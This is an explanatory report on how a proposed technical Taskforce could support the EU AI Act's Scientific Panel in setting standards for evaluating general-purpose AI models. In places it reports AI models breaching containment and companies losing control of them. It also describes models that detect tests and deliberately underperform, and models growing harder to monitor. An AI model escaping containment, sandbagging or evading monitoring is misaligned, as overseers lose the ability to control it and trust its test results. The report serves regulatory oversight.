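# How a technical Taskforce could support the Scientific Panel on general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act

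## Who oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act?

The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts is a group of up to 60 specialists who advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, on general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Panel was created by the AI Act of 2024, which the Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence anywhere. Its members warn the Commission of large-scale risks, help to develop ways of testing models and advise on which models need the strictest rules. Most members also have a university job.

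In November 2024, well before the Panel had members, four researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, and Interface, a European technology think tank, proposed a standing technical Taskforce to take over some of the Panel's work. The EU has not set one up. The case for doing so depends on what the Panel has to do and which other bodies already have the relevant powers and staff.

### Models, systems and systemic risk

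A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is an AI model that can do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The usual example is a large language model that can draft letters, write code and translate. An AI system is the working software product, which infers from its input what output to produce, such as a prediction, text, a recommendation or a decision. A model is only a component, and someone has to add an interface, and often instructions and data, before people can use it.

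Suppose a recruitment firm licenses a language model from OpenAI and builds software on it that ranks job applications. OpenAI's model is the GPAI model, and the ranking software is an AI system. The software is closely regulated because the European Commission lists CV-sorting as an example of a "high-risk" use. OpenAI and the recruitment firm have separate duties because each is the "provider" of a different thing. A provider is any person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for payment or free. This legal definition appears in *Article 68*, an annotated copy of the article on the Panel from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

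Providers of GPAI models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties under the Act. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread through the products that other companies build on the model. For example, a fault in the model behind the recruitment firm's software could affect far more people than the applicants the software ranks, because the same fault could appear in thousands of products at once.

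The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out two ways a model can enter this category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing 10¹⁵ of these operations a second, would take a little under twelve days to reach that threshold. The second is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria such as the number of its parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the size of its training data and the number of registered users. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure against attack.

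Training compute is fairly easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do, so hard cases require technical judgement. The Panel's tasks include advising on these cases.

### Who decides and who advises

The AI Office supervises GPAI models and has the power to make decisions about them. It is part of the Commission, and the Act defines references to the Office as references to the Commission, so its decisions are legally the Commission's. No national authority shares this role. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, describe the Commission's competence over GPAI models as "exclusive". The Omnibus also made the Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or one from the same corporate group, and of AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's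 own models, so the Office oversees both the models and the chatbot.

Market surveillance authorities also make decisions, but about AI systems. They are public bodies, nearly all national, that check products on the market and can order a provider to correct or withdraw them. One of them would handle the recruitment firm's ranking software, because the firm did not make the underlying model. If OpenAI had written the same software itself, the case would go to the AI Office, but some systems stay with national authorities whoever made the model. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, lists several kinds, including AI in products already under EU safety law, AI in the administration of justice, and systems used by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The amended Article 75, in the Future of Life Institute's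 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds critical infrastructure to these. An authority that lacks the expertise for a case may ask the Panel for help.

The AI Board, which brings together the EU's member states, advises and coordinates but does not rule on individual models. The Commission consults it on how many experts the Panel should have, and the AI Office must inform it before acting on a formal warning from the Panel. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, the Board reviewed incidents, new AI capabilities and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Irish Presidency of the EU Council chaired the meeting, but under rules the members endorsed there, the Board will in future elect its chair for two years.

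The Advisory Forum also gives advice, on behalf of people with a stake in the rules. Its members come from academia, civil society and industry, including start-ups, and the EU's fundamental rights agency, its cybersecurity agency and standardisation bodies have a permanent role, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). At a meeting in November 2026, the members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones, the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports. The AI Office also asked them for their views on AI companions and AI agents.

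The Scientific Panel is also an adviser, with a narrower membership and a stronger guarantee of independence. Article 68 requires every member to have scientific or technical expertise and forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone. Unlike the Board or the Forum, the Panel can, on its own initiative, send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal and reasoned warning about a particular model. The Office must evaluate the alert but decides for itself whether to act on it.

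### The Panel's members

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) ("the Implementing Regulation") sets the rules on membership. The Commission selects up to 60 experts after a public call, for renewable two-year terms. The recitals describe the limit as a compromise between a workable panel and one with enough variety of expertise, and commit the Commission to reviewing it in light of experience.

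The Commission considers nationality as well as expertise when appointing the Panel. It must appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each EU member state and each of the three other European Economic Area countries (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The minimum applies only if a suitable candidate comes forward and the Panel can still cover the subjects it needs. At least four-fifths of the Panel must be nationals of these 30 countries.

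The European Commission's published list of members includes at least one national from each of the 27 EU states, Norway and Iceland, but none from Liechtenstein. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three. By the nationalities listed, 49 of the 60 members count towards the required four-fifths, one more than the minimum of 48, so the Commission could have taken only one more expert from outside the European Economic Area. The other eleven members include two each from Britain, Canada and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of them.

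Members serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities. During their term they must not be employees of an AI provider or under contract to one in a way "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". That qualification probably matters a good deal because most members work at universities, and the definition of a provider is wide enough that it could in some cases include a university that puts its own AI system on the market. The ban applies only during the term, so a past job at an AI company does not by itself exclude a candidate.

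Disclosure rules cover much of what the ban leaves out. Each member must declare any interest that might compromise their independence, or that others might reasonably see as doing so, including relevant circumstances of close family. Members must update the declaration when their situation changes, and the Panel's support staff publish it with the member's CV. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

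The Panel recommends a Chair and a Vice-Chair from among its members by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. They serve for the same two years as the Panel, and the Commission can renew their term once. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as Chair and Nicolas Moës as Vice-Chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge, two other current members of the centre and two former members are also on the Panel. Five of the Panel's 60 members therefore have ties to one research centre, which suggests that the pool of specialists is still small.

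Recruitment for the Scientific Panel was slow. The Commission opened its call for 60 members on 16 June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Applications closed on 14 September, and the Commission announced its choices eight and a half months later, on 1 June 2026. It put candidates who met the criteria but were not selected on a reserve list, from which it can replace a member it dismisses.

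According to the European Commission, the 60 selected members together cover the evaluation of GPAI models' capabilities, risk assessment methods, technical safeguards, misuse, offensive cyber capabilities, the security of providers, emerging systemic risks and the measurement of computing power. Members from outside academia work in civil society, independent research or organisations with links to the public sector. Panel members receive no salary, but the Commission reimburses their travel and pays them for tasks that the AI Office has requested and that the Commission has appointed them to carry out.

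### From the Act to enforcement

The EU phased in the rules on GPAI models over two years:

- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force, the date that the European Commission gives in its explanatory memorandum to the Omnibus.
- **7 March 2025:** The Commission adopts the Implementing Regulation on the Panel.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties of GPAI model providers begin to apply, and so does Article 68.
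- **1 June 2026:** The Commission appoints the Panel's 60 members.
- **27 July 2026:** The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains its powers to enforce the rules on GPAI models. The AI Office's sole competence over certain AI systems starts on the same day, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* notes.

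Providers had therefore been under these duties for ten months before the Panel had any members, and the members then had two months to prepare before enforcement began. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. The Panel's first term ends in the middle of 2028, so national authorities may not need much of its help until that term is nearly over. For now, the demand for its help comes from the AI Office and concerns GPAI models.

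That demand came quickly, when the Panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) five days later. By late November, members had contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Office asked both companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November the members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

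The Panel has 60 part-time experts and a long list of tasks. Part-time experts can draft good questions, but finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen also requires designing a test, getting access to the model, running the test many times and checking the results. The Commission normally assigns each task to one lead member and two helpers, so the Panel could handle 20 tasks at a time if every member were available and nobody took on two. The AI Office has its own technical staff, but its evaluation unit had only 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). This leaves open the question of who does the technical work behind the Panel's advice.

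## What is the proposed technical Taskforce, and what problem is it meant to solve?

The proposed Taskforce would do some of the technical work behind the Panel's advice. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes a vetted group of independent researchers who would write and regularly update standards for testing GPAI models, and check whether tests met them. It is a working paper, a format RAND uses to share early insights and invite comments. An appendix marks which of the Panel's tasks the Taskforce could take over or help with, but the paper focuses mainly on the quality of the tests.

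### Tests with legal consequences

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The most familiar kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. A human uplift study compares people who use the model with people who do not, for example to see whether it helps novices plan a laboratory procedure.

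Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models. Article 92 allows the AI Office to run its own evaluations or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can demand access to a model, but its request must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing (European Commission, *Article 92*).

Paskov and colleagues point out that a bad evaluation result could lead the Office to demand more information, require the provider to reduce the risk, take the model off the market or, in extreme cases, fine the provider. At the time, the EU was the only jurisdiction that could require such evaluations, and the Office had not yet decided how to conduct its own.

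Nobody had set standards for the quality of the tests either. A provider could have chosen an easy test, run it once and reported a reassuring score, and the Office would have had no agreed basis for rejecting it. A badly built test could also have made a harmless model look dangerous. A few months later, the International AI Safety Report 2025 called the "absence of clear risk assessment standards and rigorous evaluations" an urgent policy problem, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes.

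### Four qualities of a good evaluation

The proposed standards were meant to promote four qualities: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. These come from research on evaluation and from standards in other industries, and were offered as a starting point.

**Internal validity** means that a result is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. The paper cites research in which rewording or restructuring a benchmark substantially changed the scores. Even with the wording unchanged, scores varied when one researcher ran GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, ten times. A standard could prevent such failures by specifying the number of questions and the statistical tests, and by requiring evaluators to randomise the order of questions. It could also require evidence that the model had not seen the questions in training.

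Simple arithmetic shows why the number of questions matters. GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of GPQA, has 198 questions. Suppose a model answers 60% of them correctly. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 53% to about 67%. If a provider had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 65%, this test could not show whether the model exceeded that threshold. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points would require about 2,300 questions, because halving its width takes four times as many questions.

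Running the same 198 questions ten times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the evaluator could still have happened to pick questions that suit the model. Comparing two models is even harder. If each took a separate test of this length and scored around 60%, a gap of up to about 10 points between them could be due to chance. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows that margin.

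**External validity** is the extent to which a result predicts how a model will behave outside the test. The paper's example is Llama 3, which Meta released for anyone to download. Meta tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests, but users could cheaply remove its safeguards through fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples. Even a refusal rate measured to a tenth of a point would have been little help in predicting what a malicious user could do with the model.

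A standard for external validity could require evaluators to define the risk before they design the test, involve experts in the subject, and record how the test differs from real use. It could also require strong "elicitation", which means bringing out everything a model can do. To do this, evaluators may fine-tune the model, improve their instructions to it, or add "scaffolding", software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps.

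**Reproducibility** means that repeating a test with the same data, code and conditions gives a consistent result. The paper says the field had given this little attention. Suppose a provider reports that its model failed to break into a computer network, but leaves out which tools the model had and how many attempts it made. If the AI Office repeats the test and the model succeeds, the Office cannot tell whether the provider made a mistake or used a different set-up. A standard could require providers to share data, code and a full description of the set-up. They would have to share these securely, partly because published questions tend to end up in training data. According to the paper, some evaluations cannot be reproducible, but evaluators should justify each exception.

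**Portability** means that different organisations can run the same evaluation on their own equipment without much extra engineering. This matters in the EU because providers, the AI Office and the Office's appointed experts may all need to test the same model. If a provider's test works only with its internal software, the others may have to rebuild the test before they can check the result. The paper calls for "plug and play" software that works with any model and does not leak confidential information. It identified few shared tools in 2024. Two came from METR, an American evaluation organisation, and a third, Inspect, from the British government's AI Safety Institute.

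### Why a standing body

Paskov and colleagues think that writing these requirements into a fixed rulebook might do more harm than having no rulebook. Models gain new abilities, sometimes abruptly, and people find new uses for them and new ways to cause harm. Benchmarks also become less reliable as their questions leak into training data. Under fixed rules, providers could keep passing an approved test long after it had stopped measuring anything useful. Paskov and colleagues suggest updating the standards about every twelve months, or sooner if the Panel sends a qualified alert.

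More recent evidence for the point about benchmarks comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) combined automated and manual analysis of test logs to find threats to the benchmark's validity, and produced a revised version with 39 tasks. The revision widens the margin of error; by the same arithmetic as before, a score of 60% on 39 tasks has a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 75%. Whether better tasks justify that wider margin depends on what the test is for, and a rule written in advance is unlikely to settle the question.

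Formal standard-setting in Europe has also been slow. CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards organisations, are drafting technical standards for the AI Act. In October 2025, they announced exceptional measures to have key standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They asked their AI committee to form something rather like a taskforce, a small group of experts already active in the work who would finish six of the most delayed drafts.

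A small Taskforce could update its standards faster than a large committee, but AI would still be hard to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) give several reasons: a system's behaviour varies between runs, depends on data and changes over the system's life, and evaluation practices are immature. A Taskforce could not write a good standard for a test that nobody yet knows how to build.

The paper openly assumes that good standards improve risk management, and that standards carry more weight when they come from institutions able to enforce them. It also assumes that one dedicated body would produce better standards than many separate discussions between companies, regulators and researchers, and that the benefits would exceed the costs. The paper argues for these assumptions but does not test them, and it acknowledges that the evidence is sparse. It also lists ways in which the Taskforce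 could fail or backfire.

### Members and duties

The Taskforce's members would be technical experts from universities, civil society, firms that audit AI models, regulators and governments, with the government experts serving in a personal capacity. The paper suggests placing the Taskforce within either the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum. That choice would affect its membership, because only the Forum admits people from industry. In either case, the paper calls for a regular way for outsiders, including company experts, to contribute. It does not specify how many members the Taskforce would need or what it would cost.

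The Taskforce would have three groups of duties, one of which is to keep risk categories and tests aligned. The Code of Practice, a set of commitments for GPAI providers still being drafted when the paper appeared, was to contain an initial list of systemic risks. The Taskforce would work with the Panel to keep the list current and describe experiments to test whether each risk is present. For loss of control, for example, it might specify a test of whether a model tries to copy itself out of a closed environment. It would draw on incident reports, forecasts of new capabilities and providers' "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

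The Taskforce would also publish and revise the evaluation standards. The same standards would guide providers, the AI Office and outside evaluators. The Taskforce would identify evaluations for which a standard would not improve safety, so that researchers could keep experimenting with new methods.

The remaining duties concern quality control. The Taskforce would approve outside evaluators, set their rules of conduct and periodically review whether they were still fit for the work. This role is based on that of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The Taskforce would also audit the methods and results of evaluations, before and after a model's release.

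Quality control would probably take up most of the Taskforce's time, because it would have to check a new set of results for every important model but update standards only once a year. It would audit the AI Office's evaluations as well as the companies', so if it sat within the Panel, it would be checking the work of the Office that the Panel advises.

### What providers would owe the Taskforce

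The proposal depends heavily on cooperation from AI companies, because nobody can audit an evaluation from its final score alone. The companies would hand over benchmark scores, descriptions of the tests, sample questions and the model's responses. They would explain their elicitation methods, the tools the model could use, and how much time and staff they had spent on each evaluation. They would also disclose the model's design, number of parameters, training data and the computing power used in training.

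Members would need to work with the models too. The paper asks for:

- the product as customers will use it;
- "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers;
- versions without safety measures, which can otherwise hide what a model is able to do;
- the ability to fine-tune the model;
- related models, and separate parts of the product such as content filters and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message);
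- the training data, or at least descriptions and examples of it.

How much companies disclosed would depend on the risk under study and on the Taskforce's security. The AI Office would decide which documents were sufficient, while the Taskforce would decide how much access it needed to the model. This would give an advisory group considerable influence over companies' most valuable secrets. To limit leaks, the proposal suggests software that allows detailed tests without handing over the model's parameters, secure rooms on the provider's premises, and legally enforceable confidentiality. The hope was that the Code of Practice would turn these requests into formal commitments.

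### What the Code of Practice changed

The final Code, published in July 2025, contains no commitment to a Taskforce, but it includes much of what the authors wanted from evaluations. The text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to ensure internal validity, external validity and reproducibility when they evaluate models with systemic risk. Its definitions of these terms are close to those in the 2024 paper. Portability is not a separate requirement, although the Code mentions public interfaces and shared tools as ways to show that a test is reproducible.

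The Code also grants much of the requested access, but to a provider's own evaluation teams and the outside evaluators it appoints. Where appropriate, both groups should be able to study a model's internal activity and test the version with the fewest safety measures. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Providers must normally also appoint independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no qualified evaluators. The AI Office can ask for a detailed description of the evaluations and their results.

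The EU therefore now has standards for GPAI evaluations, but they are general. The Code mentions "large enough sample sizes", for instance, without giving a number or a method for choosing one, so a provider and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about whether 198 questions are enough. The Code is also voluntary. Providers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

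Two months earlier, Paskov and three other researchers had offered more practical guidance in RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). It collects practices for the same three qualities that the Code requires, and covers benchmarks and human uplift studies from design through implementation and execution to documentation. A Taskforce would maintain roughly this material, but no EU body is responsible for keeping it up to date.

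Formal standards have not filled the gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standards in preparation at CEN and CENELEC concern high-risk AI systems. Once the Commission approves them, companies that follow them will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, a presumption the Code cannot provide. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has delayed technical standards for GPAI models to test the Code first.

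The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules for the Commission's own evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request a model's parameters or the same access as the provider's employees, and can make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation also covers the independence of outside experts and the security of confidential information. It sets no standard for the tests, so the Commission could obtain full access to a model and still run a test with too few questions.

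### How good are evaluations now?

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the problems described in 2024 persist. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) note that the Act lists broad risks without specifying which tests count as evidence of them. They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, rewrote each in four ways and placed it in a simulated work setting. They then scored 18 models for safety. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item, the scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100.

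Some of that fall is built into the method, because the lowest of several scores can never exceed their average. A human reviewer also judged that 17% of a sample of the rewritten items no longer tested the original harm. Even so, a model's rating can depend heavily on whether the evaluator reports the average or the worst case, and the Code has no rule on which to use. The team built its software on Inspect, one of the few portable tools the 2024 paper found.

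Elicitation can change results just as much. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A provider could truthfully report either figure. The Code requires evaluators to match the efforts of the people likely to misuse the model, who would presumably try more than once. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with this requirement, gives five-attempt scores as one example of good elicitation.

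Missing details also make results hard to check. *EvalCards* (2025) describes an attempt to fill in a standard summary card for three models from their public documents. One card shows a score of 84.8 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, but has "N.A" in the column for how the answers were scored. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, to check what three of the most detailed company reports from spring 2025 included and omitted.

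The gap looks widest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most existing methods suit models that stay on a company's servers. They propose evaluation approaches for open-weight models and review 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the approaches they checked, and most met none. The 2024 paper described the same problem with Llama 3, and this review documents it across a much larger group of models.

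A model may also detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it does, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

The 2024 paper does not mention this threat to external validity, but the Code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated among the possible sources of systemic risk. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. It requires evaluators to minimise this risk but does not specify how to tell whether a model has noticed a test. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic about a related concern, reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

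### Checking the evaluators and their results

The AI Office has begun to address part of the quality control that the Taskforce would have handled. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the response as positive, with some questions and concerns, and notes that the Office's views may change as the field develops.

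The AI Office has planned another workshop for January 2027, on "embedded" evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long evaluators should stay, what they should see and what they may publish. It also asks who could grade the evaluators, and suggests the AI Office as a possibility. The 2024 proposal would have given the grading to the Taskforce.

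Checking evaluators' results is harder than choosing good evaluators. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests can show what a company did, but the Office needs technical staff to judge whether the company's tests were sound. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argue that the Act's most demanding duties still rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

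## Which of the Scientific Panel's tasks could the Taskforce take on?

Paskov and colleagues thought that the Taskforce could take over one of the Panel's eight tasks, partly or fully, and work closely with the Panel on two more. They placed the other five outside the Taskforce's mandate. This is a sensible first sketch, but it classifies each task as a whole, and most of the tasks combine technical work that outsiders could do with judgements that belong to the Panel. Four months after the paper appeared, the Commission banned Panel members from delegating their responsibilities, so the Panel may not be able to hand over even that one task in full.

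### The eight tasks and the three labels

Article 68(3) of the Act (in the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy) requires the Panel to advise and support the AI Office and lists eight tasks. Five concern GPAI models and systems, and three concern market surveillance. The words "in particular" introduce the list, so the Office can probably ask for help with other tasks too.

In an appendix to their paper, Paskov and colleagues give each task one of three labels:

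- **T** marks work that the Panel could delegate to the Taskforce, partly or fully, because it bears directly on evaluation standards.
- **TP** marks work that overlaps with evaluation but goes beyond the Taskforce's duties. The two bodies would keep in close dialogue about it.
- **P** marks work outside the Taskforce's mandate.

| Task in Article 68(3) | Label | What a Taskforce could contribute | What the Panel would keep |
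|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(i) Alerting the AI Office to systemic risks | TP | Test results, checks on evidence | The vote to issue an alert |
| (a)(ii) Helping to develop evaluation tools, methods and benchmarks | T | Building, running and documenting tests | Advice on what to test and on pass marks |
| (a)(iii) Advising on which models pose systemic risk | P | Capability tests | Advice on whether a model belongs in the category |
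| (a)(iv) Advising on the classification of other models and systems | P | Occasional tests of how general a model is | Advice on how the Act's definitions apply |
| (a)(v) Helping to develop tools and templates | TP | Forms for reporting evaluations | Advice on all other forms |
| (b) Supporting market surveillance authorities at their request | P | Published test standards | The answer to the authority's question |
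| (c) Supporting cross-border market surveillance | P | Test methods that several authorities can share | Advice to the joint investigation |
| (d) Supporting the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure | P | Little, unless the dispute turns on test results | Technical advice to the Office |

The tasks come from the Act and the labels from the paper. The last two columns are inferences from the wording of the tasks and from the duties that the paper gives the Taskforce.

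A task labelled P stays with the Panel, whose role is to give advice. When a model might belong in the systemic-risk category, for example, the Panel advises and the Commission decides. The label T does not transfer any decision either. The Panel's task is to contribute to evaluation methods, so it could hand over only that contribution.

### Warning of systemic risks

The Panel can send a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, the alert must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the Panel's reasons. Before sending an alert, members have to follow research, read incident reports, compare accounts of what happened and sometimes test a model.

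This task is labelled TP, and Paskov and colleagues single it out as the one on which dialogue matters most. They mention its role in "construct validity", or whether a test measures what its designers think it measures. They do not elaborate, but the likely reason is that alerts can help improve tests and vice versa. Suppose a model passes every test for autonomous hacking, and the Panel then learns that it broke into a company's network. The test designers would learn from the alert that they had missed something. A new test could also give the Panel its first sign of a danger.

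The label seems right, because much of the evidence for an alert has little to do with evaluations. Besides the loss-of-control incidents, the Panel's special meeting in October 2026 covered the prospect of AI improving itself and how far people can still monitor what models do, according to the European Commission's page on the Panel. The best evidence about a real breach is usually in the company's own logs, and a group that specialises in testing has no particular advantage in getting them. The Taskforce could still help by trying to reproduce the behaviour under controlled conditions. Only Panel members can vote on an alert, and it needs a majority of them, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled.

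### Building tests

Only the task of helping to develop evaluation tools and methods, including benchmarks, has the label T. This work involves choosing which ability to measure, writing the test items, building the software that runs them and checking the scores. For a test of hacking ability, it can mean setting up dozens of mock computer networks and confirming that a skilled person can break into each one. Most of this work is engineering, which a standing group could do much more easily than part-time advisers.

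The reason to hand this work to the Taskforce is to save the Panel time, since the Panel already has plenty of expertise. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for specialists in benchmarking, red-teaming and human uplift studies, and some Panel members know the subject of the Taskforce proposal very well. Panel member Lorenzo Pacchiardi gave feedback on the 2024 Taskforce paper. Markus Anderljung, also on the Panel, was first author of an earlier paper on outside scrutiny of AI models, written with two of the Taskforce paper's four authors.

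The Panel may have enough members for its first work, but they may not have enough time. The European Commission lists five areas for this work, and a team of three for each would occupy 15 of the 60 members. But three people with university jobs could spend most of a year building one good benchmark, and several of these areas would need more than one.

Setting pass marks is less clearly a technical task. A benchmark can measure how many dangerous tasks a model completes, but deciding how many are too many depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

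A simple calculation shows why. Suppose evaluators can turn a model's score into a probability *p* that the model is dangerous. Let *M* be the cost of missing a dangerous model, and *F* the cost of a false alarm, in which a regulator restricts a harmless one. Restricting the model is the better choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is as bad as restricting a safe one, the regulator should restrict any model that is more than 50% likely to be dangerous. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Given the same test results, the regulator would allow a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous in the first case and restrict it in the other two.

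Better tests would improve the estimate of *p* but would not determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger. Experts can inform that choice by estimating the damage from an attack or the losses from a delayed release, but it also depends on who would bear each. A Taskforce could report how many dangerous models each possible pass mark would probably miss, and leave the choice of mark to others.

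The Panel has no special claim to decide how much risk is acceptable either. Its members are independent scientists, and the Commission did not select them to represent the public's attitude to risk. They can recommend a pass mark and explain its consequences. In the reasonable version of T, therefore, the Taskforce builds and runs the tests, the Panel advises on what the results mean, and a body with legal authority decides how much risk is acceptable. This is only a partial delegation, so the word "fully" in the paper's definition is too strong.

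Full delegation would also be hard to reconcile with the rule in Article 68(4) that members take no instructions from anyone. If the Panel had to accept whatever methods the Taskforce chose, a member who thought a test was worthless would still have to rely on it. The Panel needs to be free to reject a test and to explain why.

### Classifying models

The Panel also advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk category. Some of this work involves measuring the computing power used in training and verifying companies' claims about it, and the Commission's call sought experts who can do both. In harder cases, the Panel has to judge what a model can do, either because the model falls below the Act's compute threshold but may be just as capable as those above it, or because it exceeds the threshold but its provider argues that it poses no systemic risk.

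Paskov and colleagues label this task P but label capability tests T. The two labels are hard to reconcile, because the advice rests on those tests. Article 51 of the Act provides for assessing high-impact capabilities with technical tools, including benchmarks.

Tests could become even more important. A report by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, proposes a "dual-trigger" method of identifying systemic risk, which combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks to give a fuller picture of the harm a model might do. According to the report, safety benchmarks are still in development. If the Commission classified models with a method like this, the people who wrote the benchmarks would have considerable influence over which companies faced the strictest rules.

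Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, 40% of the Act's threshold, and the model solves as many hacking tasks as much larger ones. The Taskforce could write the test, run it and report the score with its margin of error. The Panel would still have to consider whether skill at hacking alone makes the model's capabilities equivalent, how many people use the model, and whether a fault could spread through products built on it. Nobody could answer these questions from a hacking score, which is a good reason to leave the advice with the Panel.

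It is not a good reason to treat the whole task as outside the Taskforce's mandate. If no Panel member had time to examine the test, the Panel would largely have to accept the score, and the Taskforce would be shaping the classification, a role no one had given it. TP would have been a better label because it would have made the Taskforce's influence visible and given the Panel a reason to insist on seeing the logs and to ask for repeat runs.

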